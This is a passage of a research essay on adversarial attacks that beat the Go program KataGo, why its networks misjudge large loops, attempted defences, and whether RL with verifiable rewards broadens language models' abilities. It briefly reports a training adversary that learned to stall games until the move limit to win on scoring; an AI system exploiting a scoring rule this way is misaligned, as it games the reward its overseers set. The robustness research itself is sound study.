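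The paper's proof concerns the wide part and shows that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. While both sides can still win, players can use their moves to send each other information. On half of a Go board, each can send at least 1,000 bits, which is enough to announce which of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies it is using. The strategies can then follow a fixed table that lists who should win each pairing, with the designated loser throwing the game. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a circle of this size.

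These strategies play Go terribly, so their existence is weak evidence about strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that circles become rare near the top, and support this with experiments on nine games. But the results of such experiments depend on which strategies are included. Ordinary programs of varying strength could look almost perfectly ordered until someone trained an adversary against one of them.

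The paper also analyses a simplified model in which strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo, so the model must put all four in the same layer. The model can still hold if KataGo is far from perfect play, which is plausible because a perfect player would have no such weakness. But then a superhuman program need not be in the narrow upper part of the spinning top, and the model gives no reason to expect existing programs to be free of such weaknesses.

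Czarnecki and colleagues recommend training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. In their layered model, the program improves reliably if each new strategy beats every member of the population, and the population is at least as large as the lowest layer its members occupy. The layer containing the giant circle has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, so no real population could be large enough there. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Go, though populations may still help in practice. The researchers also warn that training can produce highly exploitable strategies, and they cite weaknesses that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

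### How a good rule of thumb fails on a loop

Large loops were rare in self-play, so training did little to make KataGo judge them correctly. But rarity doesn't explain why the errors arose, since KataGo generalises well to most other positions absent from its training.

Wu's explanation starts with the design of KataGo's network, which was convolutional. It processed the board in a series of layers, and in each layer every point combined information from itself and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone therefore reached a point only after passing through many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

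A network like this can count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If the total from the east is three and a stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four to the west. It also passes totals from west to east. When the stones form a line or branch like a tree, each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route, so adding up the totals gives the right answer.

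In a loop, counts of the same liberty arrive from both sides. If a loop of 20 stones has six liberties, then after 20 layers the total arriving from the east includes all six, and so does the total from the west, which makes 12. After 40 layers, the totals have gone round twice and add up to 24. The network would then treat a group close to capture as if it had plenty of liberties. To avoid this, it would need to track where each liberty came from or which part of the loop it had already counted, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn.

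Wu, posting as lightvector, gave a shorter version of the explanation in a Go forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*. The simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. When it should fail, the loop often survives anyway because it has enough liberties or eyes, so even some of the rare games with loops reinforce the wrong method. Small loops cause no trouble because the ring of stones around every eye is so common and compact that the network learns to recognise it directly.

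The strongest evidence that the loop itself matters comes from edited positions. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappears when the loop is broken, even if the group inside remains surrounded. The misjudgement seems to occur whether the loop's liberties lie outside it or between it and the group inside. A commenter had doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo solves those problems only when there is no large loop.

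Loops also break a common rule about eyes, as Wu explained on the podcast All Things Go (published in edited form by Go Magic). Some apparent eyes are false because the opponent can threaten some of the surrounding stones and force the owner to fill the space. As a rough guide, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group can live with two apparently false eyes if it forms a loop that keeps the stones beside one eye connected through the other. Go players call this a two-headed dragon. The eye rule would wrongly classify this group as dead. The adversary exploits the opposite error, in which double counting makes a dying loop look safe. Both errors come from applying a rule that suits ordinary groups to a loop.

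Wang and colleagues looked for the misjudgement inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that one position contained a complete loop and the other didn't. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both positions, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two very differently. The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer.

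At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels, each of which holds one number for each point, differed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions. In a control pair where the loop was already broken, swapping the stones had no unusual effect on them. This is good evidence that the problem is specific to loops. It's weaker evidence about how the error arises, because the networks with and without cyclic training already differed noticeably by layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues caution that the differences at layer 26 may be an effect of the misjudgement rather than its cause.

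The experiments therefore support Wu's claim about which positions cause trouble more strongly than they support double counting as the exact mechanism. Wu put the probability above 70% that the main reason is the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data, even if the details turn out to differ.

### Would a different architecture have avoided the problem?

Researchers had reason to suspect convolution because the cyclic attack had worked on many Go programs, all of which used it or probably did. To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which can combine information from across the whole board in a single layer. If KataGo was vulnerable because information had to pass from neighbour to neighbour, the new network might not be.

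The researchers trained the new network from scratch on its own self-play games, using 563 V100 days. They began with 4 layers and moved to 8 and then 16. They estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals, of which the network won two. It lost the other after falling behind in the flying dagger, the opening that Shin Jin-seo later chose against KataGo. Unlike KataGo, the transformer had not trained on specially made positions from that opening, so this loss may be another example of poor coverage.

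The transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After training against the transformer, a new version of the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack.

The new adversary took an additional 409 V100 days to train. Including the original adversary's training, the total was more than four times the compute used to train the transformer. That compute is relevant to how difficult the attack was, but the result still shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, because the transformer had the same problem without convolutional layers in its main body.

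To test whether 16 layers are too few to analyse a large loop, Tseng and colleagues tried the transformer on smaller boards, where loops are shorter and the analysis should be easier. It was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, and it misjudged a cyclic position that they constructed on an 11×11 board. They conclude that slightly more depth would be unlikely to help, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different architecture would help.

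They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger, with no sign of the trend reversing. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

An observation by Wang and colleagues suggests that getting stronger could make a program easier to exploit by removing protection it had by accident. An early version of the adversary, which often attacked large groups without loops, did worse against an old KataGo network than against newer ones. The old network didn't seem to understand the trap any better, but when far ahead it often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. A stronger player learns that such moves usually waste points and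 stops making them.

Architecture makes some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that added transformer layers. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, what the paper calls the attack probability was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the hybrid. Their mean squared errors in judging cyclic positions were 2.58 and 1.07, respectively.

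Those numbers are less encouraging than they appear. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, a network that rated every position as even would have a mean squared error of 1. If Ju and colleagues used that scale, as errors above 1 suggest, the hybrid improved from strongly favoring the wrong player to doing about as well as a network that rates every position as even. The 24 games also came from an adversary trained against KataGo. The pure transformer did well against that adversary too, losing only 2.5% of games, but it did worse against a new one that Tseng and colleagues trained against it.

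On 29 July 2026, KataGo's developers released their first official version that supports transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They uploaded the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play over to them. In September they said the new networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems. The change supersedes the 2024 judgment of Tseng and colleagues that transformers were less suited to Go than convolutional networks.

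These announcements cover playing strength and speed, so they don't show how the new networks handle cyclic groups. A low loss rate against the old adversary wouldn't show whether the architecture helped, because KataGo's training has included cyclic positions since December 2022 and the improvement could come from that data. Separating the two effects would require training both kinds of network on the same games and then training a fresh adversary against each.

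### How much does each explanation account for?

The coverage explanation has the best experimental support. Wu said in a podcast conversation published by Go Magic that adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training corrected the vast majority of the ones it used to misjudge. If enough ordinary games had contained large loops, KataGo would probably have learned to judge most of them on its own.

Self-play is only one way to get poor coverage, though. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate. But Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, without self-play, and it also did badly on cyclic positions. Large loops are rare in both human games and self-play. Self-play may make matters worse, because both sides share the same blind spot, but a program can acquire the weakness without it.

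Architecture seems to affect how severe the problem is and how easily an existing attack transfers. But it can be the main explanation only if a different architecture, trained on similarly few loops, withstands an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

The rarity of loops in self-play doesn't fully explain the failure, because KataGo also failed to generalise. The rule for capturing stones is the same whatever shape they form, so a program that counted liberties according to that rule would judge a loop correctly without ever having seen one. KataGo apparently learned a method that works on ordinary groups but gives wrong answers on loops, and training seldom exposed the error because loops were rare. Either better coverage of loops in training or better generalisation could have prevented the failure.

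People show that better generalisation is possible. Wu said in the same podcast that a two-headed dragon can fool human players at first too, but they usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it. They can then apply it to loops of different sizes in different parts of the board. Neural networks seem to need many examples covering many variations, and the number of variations grows quickly because a cyclic fight can involve different numbers of liberties, eyes of different sizes, and three or four groups at once. Wu expects that there will always be some combination on which the network fails, even after extensive training on loops.

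The comparison is not entirely fair to KataGo, because a person who hears an explanation learns which belief was wrong and why, and already knows that the rule for capturing stones applies to any shape. KataGo has to work out its mistake mainly from the results of games. A loss after 300 moves shows that something went wrong, but not that the cause was miscounted liberties. Although the win signal was accurate about every loop that KataGo lost, each loss taught it much less than an explanation teaches a person.

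## Can further training remove the weakness in Go?

If KataGo misjudged large loops because they were rare in its training, training on more of them should help. It has helped a great deal against the particular attacks used in that training, but it hasn't yet produced a network that withstands a new adversary trained against that network.

### KataGo's own remedy

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other loops that the network misjudged. The developers added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate against the new networks fell to zero.

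That adversary had trained against an older network, so its failure showed only that KataGo could now handle one fixed attack. An adaptive attack, developed against the defended system, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of the new training. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

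Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, each with more than twice as much of this training. To attack the first, from December 2023, they trained the adversary for several months, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the same adversary won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits against the second network, from May 2024.

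But the researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary further, this time against the May 2024 network. After 293 V100 days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building a larger, oblong loop. This additional training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network, which was about 41,500 V100 days.

People can still copy these attacks, but doing so is harder than before. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes Pelrine's games against the December 2023 network. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make the first of the two new cyclic attacks work at 512 visits, and had to disguise the final threat as an ordinary capture of other stones because KataGo otherwise detected the danger in time. The second attack, which uses a larger loop, was easier, and Pelrine won with it on the third try at 4,096 visits. Pelrine had won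 14 of 15 games against a network from before the seeded positions were added to training.

### The gift attack

One of the new attacks didn't use a loop. Tseng and colleagues wanted to find different weaknesses, so they started training this adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to attack loops. The trained adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training the network.

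This attack depends on a rule against repetition. Without one, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever, so most versions of Go have a superko rule that forbids recreating an earlier board position. The attack goes like this:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to an adversary group that is as good as dead. It adds a second stone beside the first, which gains nothing.
2. The adversary plays one stone and captures both.
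3. KataGo would now like to capture that one stone. But this would return the board to how it stood before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary makes a second eye. The dead group is now alive.

The recapture is illegal only under positional superko, which forbids repeating an earlier arrangement of stones regardless of whose turn it is. Situational superko forbids a repeat only when the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture, because it was KataGo's turn before step 1 and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture.

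KataGo trained under these rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the superko rule, although the correct result did. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm.

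This gap in training coverage is less obvious than the one behind the loops. KataGo had trained on many of these shapes and under the rule, but rarely on positions where the two interacted. Training on more ordinary games containing the shape would mostly have reinforced the mistake. The developers learned which combination they needed to add only after an adversary had found it.

Further training worked against the gift attack once KataGo's developers knew about it. The gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. More search also helps, since the damage is only two or three moves ahead. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

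### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's remedy relies on people to find and write down the positions KataGo misjudges. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this with iterated adversarial training. They began with the original KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the updated victim.

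At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played badly. In most rounds, the next adversary then found another loop that worked, at least when the victim did little search.

The new loops differed mainly in what was inside them. The first round's adversary used a small living group, and the second a very large one. The seventh and eighth used kos, which are shapes where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth used a small diamond. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, because the answer is to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the loop. The network didn't generalise between them nearly as well.

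Wu again attributes this slow progress to the enormous variety of cyclic fights. Once an adversary has found one kind that works, it gains little by looking for more. If so, each round trained the victim on only one or two kinds.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries against the final victim alone. One started from the same early, non-cyclic version as the gift adversary but still learned to capture loops, which suggests that loops remained the easiest weakness to find.

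| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 KataGo, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 KataGo | Cyclic, trained further | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 KataGo | Cyclic, trained further | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 KataGo | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 KataGo | Larger loop | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
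| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, non-cyclic start | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, cyclic start | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The first share is 10%, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues reported, because the later study uses a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

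A strong program that loses 42% of its games to an attack still has a serious flaw if an amateur could avoid the losing moves. That win rate doesn't show that the program is exploitable, because the attacker would have to win more than half the time. But Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard they call human robustness. A system fails it if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment and without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. All the defended networks fail, because an amateur could avoid the losing moves virtually every time.

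The nine rounds also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Robustness doesn't necessarily require this loss, since a perfect player would be both strong and unexploitable. The researchers were willing to lose some strength and had switched off several of KataGo's usual training settings for simplicity.

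### Is attack or defence cheaper?

The table makes attacks look cheap, but it compares them with everything the victim's training cost, most of which went on learning to play Go. The nine rounds of defence took only 282 V100 days. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114, or 18 times as much. (No victim trained against the ninth adversary. Without it, the ratio is still almost 15.)

So defending against an attack the defender has already found takes little compute. This doesn't give the defender much of an advantage, because the defender must also find the attacks, which took about 95% of the compute used in this experiment's nine rounds.

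The defence did increase the compute needed for some attacks. The original adversary took 2,223 V100 days to reach a 97% win rate against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The fresh adversary with the non-cyclic start stalled at 4% against the final victim after 1,401 V100 days. At 256 visits, however, the fresh adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 V100 days, which was less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended network. The extra training therefore protected the victim mainly when it also used more search.

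A stalled attack also does not prove that the victim is safe. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100 days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary beat the final victim at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which training runs would generalise in this way, and they suspect the starting point and the sequence of opponents make a large difference.

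Finding attacks also took a lot of supervision. At one stage, the adversary that later found the gift attack learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to win games it would have lost if play had continued, so they began treating these games as losses, and later as worse than any normal loss. The share of games that hit the limit fell from 59% to zero.

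One proposal is to keep training the victim while attackers work on it. This is attractive because defence takes less compute than attack. Each round of defence took between 8 and 85 V100 days, while each round of attack took between 238 and 1,195. But the victim can learn only from games its defender sees. Anyone can download KataGo and train an adversary privately, so the defender might not see any sign of an attack until the adversary is fully trained.

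### Populations and equilibrium methods

A more ambitious approach is to change self-play so that it finds such weaknesses by itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest two existing methods, PSRO and DeepNash.

PSRO stands for policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. Instead of training one player against its latest copy, it builds up a population:

1. Play all the strategies in the population against one another and record the results in a table.
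2. Calculate the mixture of these strategies that the others in the table can exploit least.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture.
4. Add it to the population and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the next strategy added is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is paper alone, so scissors is added next. With all three in the population, the best mixture is one third of each. No strategy beats that mixture on average, so the process stops.

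The third step is much harder in Go, where it requires training an adversary. In the nine-round experiment, this took an average of 568 V100 days. A hundred such attacks would take about 57,000 V100 days, more than two and a half times the compute used to train the original KataGo network, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough. If step 3 misses a weakness, PSRO will stop too early, with a mixture that only appears safe.

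DeepMind trained DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego, without a population. The training algorithm, R-NaD, penalises the program for moving too far from a reference strategy, and periodically replaces the reference with the current strategy. The penalty reduces the circling that can occur in ordinary self-play. In idealised two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process converges to an equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so Go's size alone doesn't rule out the method. But Stratego is also too large for anyone to calculate how exploitable the finished program is.

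Recent experiments on smaller games show why measuring this is difficult. *GARIP* (2026) compares several such methods by freezing each trained player and training a fresh opponent to beat it. In the Coin Game, a simple two-player test, the fresh opponent scored −11.29 against the paper's own method and −11.07 against R-NaD, both of which use a moving reference strategy, but +7.83 against a method whose reference never changes. The two moving-reference methods were also far more robust than the versions of self-play without a reference.

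The negative scores are a reason for caution, though, because an opponent that copied the frozen player would average zero in a symmetric game. If these figures are the fresh opponent's average scores, as they seem to be, it did much worse than the best possible opponent. The experiment shows that R-NaD made an attack harder to learn, but not how much a better attacker could gain.

A program's robustness also doesn't always match its ordinary strength. In one of the paper's head-to-head comparisons, with 2,048 games per pairing, plain self-play won 59% of games against the new method and 67% against R-NaD. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a digital card game. Players who were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each defence had only one such test, so part of the gap could be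 luck.

Another approach is to look for many different weaknesses at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies a method called MADRID to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas. For each area and each of several reference players, it keeps the starting situation in which TiZero does worst compared with that player. This addresses the problem Wu identified, because the search continues after it finds one good exploit. A version for Go might keep the best attack for each size of loop and type of eye, but someone would have to choose the categories, and a list based on loops would have missed the gift attack.

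Samvelyan's MAESTRO applies a related idea during training. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a set of environments in which the learner falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Choosing the opponent and environment together matters because the hardest pair may not combine the opponent and environment that are each hardest on average. In Go, this would mean combining KataGo's special starting positions with a variety of opponents. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on laser tag and car racing, which are much simpler than Go at a superhuman level.

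### Where the problem stands

Adding examples has helped, but Wu considers the weakness unsolved as a basic research problem. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that nobody knows how to make neural networks reliably robust to this kind of position.

Wu may have made that judgement long before the article appeared, on 23 March 2026 according to Go Magic's listing. The podcast released its interviews with Frank Lantz and Devin Fraze between May and July 2024, according to MyPodcastData's *All Things Go* page, and Go Magic published its versions about a year and a half later. The host also describes the research on loops as a year or two old. Wu was therefore speaking at least a few months before KataGo's first official release with transformer support.

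Extra training had a similar effect in Wu's work on other rare positions. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, contains a string of more than a dozen stones that seems ready for capture, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. Wu called KataGo's normal networks hopeless at this problem. Wu then trained a version that started every game from that position, and within a week it was finding promising moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses.

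Wu had less success with a whole class of positions. For a study of openings on the 9×9 board, Wu trained a network for a few more months on that board size alone and included many positions that KataGo had misjudged. The network became much better, but its evaluations of many lines were still questionable.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and chaotic way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He added that researchers first found the trick by pitting very weak programs against strong ones. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the livestream, doesn't name the attack or the versions it works on, so Ke may have been describing results against older networks.

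The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that same month, but the researchers left it out because their attack software would have needed considerable changes to run it. We therefore can't infer from the study's win rates how the networks people use today would fare against an adversary trained to beat them.

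## Do language models trained on verifiable rewards learn only where they explore?

KataGo learned to judge loops well only after its developers put loops into its training games. Language models could develop a similar weakness if RLVR rarely samples certain problems or methods and what the models learn elsewhere does not transfer to those cases. RLVR certainly leaves many problems and methods unsampled, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on how often transfer fails.

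### Which problems, and which answers

Coverage in RLVR depends on both the prompts, which are the problems developers choose for the training set, and the answers, which the model produces and the verifier scores. A training set with no problems about circles has a gap in prompt coverage. If the set has hundreds of them, but the model uses coordinates on every one and never tries a much shorter argument, there is a gap in answer coverage.

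Once developers know about a gap in the prompts, they can fill it by writing more problems. Training on one kind of problem also often helps with others. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics alone. Its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and from 24.2% to 31.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA questions have four options each, so the model had started at the level of guessing. But accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.6%, on Countdown, the most mathematical of the three tests, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target.

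Some of what RLVR teaches seems to apply only to the training problems. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Countdown, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a restricted version that, every ten steps, kept only the strongest component of the change to each set of weights. The restricted version earned clearly lower rewards in training but did almost as well on new problems, so the extra reward from ordinary GRPO brought little extra ability at the task.

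### Why a group of wrong answers teaches nothing

Under GRPO, if every attempt in the group fails, the problem does not change the model, even if one attempt was correct until its last line. How often this happens depends on the size of the group.

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, a group of *G* attempts contains at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
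|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about 92% of groups of 8 attempts will contain no success and teach it nothing. With groups of 256, about 92% will contain a success, but this takes 32 times as many samples. Rarer solutions soon require too many attempts to be practical. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* that a model needs on average 1/*p* attempts to produce a solution with probability *p*, so one with probability 0.01% takes about 10,000.

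Sampling more attempts per problem did not reliably help in their experiments either. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 40.2% before training, 45.4% after GRPO with 8 attempts per problem and 48.7% with 32. With 64 attempts it scored only 45.1%, although training used about twice as many tokens as with 32.

Self-play avoids this difficulty because one side wins almost every game of Go, so even a random program that plays itself gets both wins and losses to learn from. RLVR is more like training the adversary that attacked KataGo. That adversary lost nearly every game at first and needed a series of easier opponents. A problem that is too hard now may become useful later, because practice on other problems can raise the model's success rate on it from 0.01% to 1%. But the hard problem's own reward contributes nothing to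 that improvement until the model first solves it.

### Does RLVR add ability or sharpen what was there?

The same formula gives a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is average-case accuracy. With a large *k*, pass@*k* shows which problems the model can solve given many attempts.

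RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because the trained model almost never solves B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared the base models to versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva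 (quantitative problems), the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses could inflate such scores. Answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get one right within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K. The base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model did so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the base models' successes.

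The researchers also found that the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning its trained version produced. They concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but does not add new ones. They contrasted this with Go, where programs discover new strategies through reinforcement learning, and with distillation, where a model can learn new methods from a stronger model's answers.

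Fang Wu and colleagues reached a similar view in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). In their tests, models trained with RLVR gained some new solutions but usually lost more. Others replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed to solve regardless of the number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RLVR can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum.

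More recently, Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with GRPO and tested each on six benchmarks. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the trained model scored below its base model at both pass@16 and pass@32. This seems to support Yue and colleagues, though the average losses at pass@32 were only 0.3, 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

Some of those comparisons are also weak evidence about ability. Someone who guessed at random on GPQA's four-option questions would get 99% of them right at least once in 16 tries, more than any of the models did. A lower pass@16 on such a test may only mean that the model varies its answers less. GRPO still fell below the base model in 10 of the 12 comparisons that don't use GPQA or CommonsenseQA, the other multiple-choice test.

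Their fourth model, the small DeepSeek model, gave a different result. It had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, and they trained it on harder problems. GRPO raised its average pass@1 over four mathematics benchmarks from 47.7% to 52.9%, and its average pass@32 slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Both the model and the training problems differed from the other experiments, so we can't tell which caused the different result.

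I think the distinction between adding abilities and sharpening existing ones matters less than the dispute suggests. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the proof 37% of the time. This is sharpening, because every step was already within the base model's range, but in practice nobody could have sampled the whole proof from the base model. Experiments with a few hundred attempts at fairly short problems are weak evidence about such cases.

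### The same verifier with a different search

GRPO compares answers from a single model, while evolution strategies compare altered copies of the model. In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, the evolution strategy made 32 copies of the model, added different random noise to each copy's parameters, and used the verifier to score each copy's answers. It then moved the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. Both methods used the same amount of computation.

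| Model | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: evolution | Pass@32: base | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

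The evolution strategy gave every model a higher pass@32 than GRPO did but a lower pass@1, and Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 fell slightly below its base model's. The differences are modest and the models are small. But both methods used the same verifiers, so the narrowing under GRPO came from how it searches and updates, not from the exactness of the reward.

Developers can also push a model towards answers it would seldom try. Lee and colleagues had a cheap language model suggest short hints, such as the name of a theorem, without solving the problem, and attached a hint to some of the training attempts. With 8 attempts per problem, the method reached an average accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as GRPO with 32 attempts, and used a fifth of the tokens. Hints drawn at random worked better than those ranked most useful, which suggests the benefit came from variety.

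Shi and colleagues give a model the correct answer and ask it to work out the reasoning, then train it to reason that way without the answer. On chemistry questions, one hour of this training brought Qwen3-8B to 73.8% accuracy, while GRPO took ten hours to reach 73.9%.

So developers can partly control answer coverage. But each of these remedies relies on existing knowledge, such as a list of known techniques or a known answer, so they would help less with a method that nobody has thought to suggest.

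### What pretraining contributes

A language model that began by producing random text would almost never write a correct proof, so RLVR depends on pretraining to make correct answers likely enough to appear in the model's samples.

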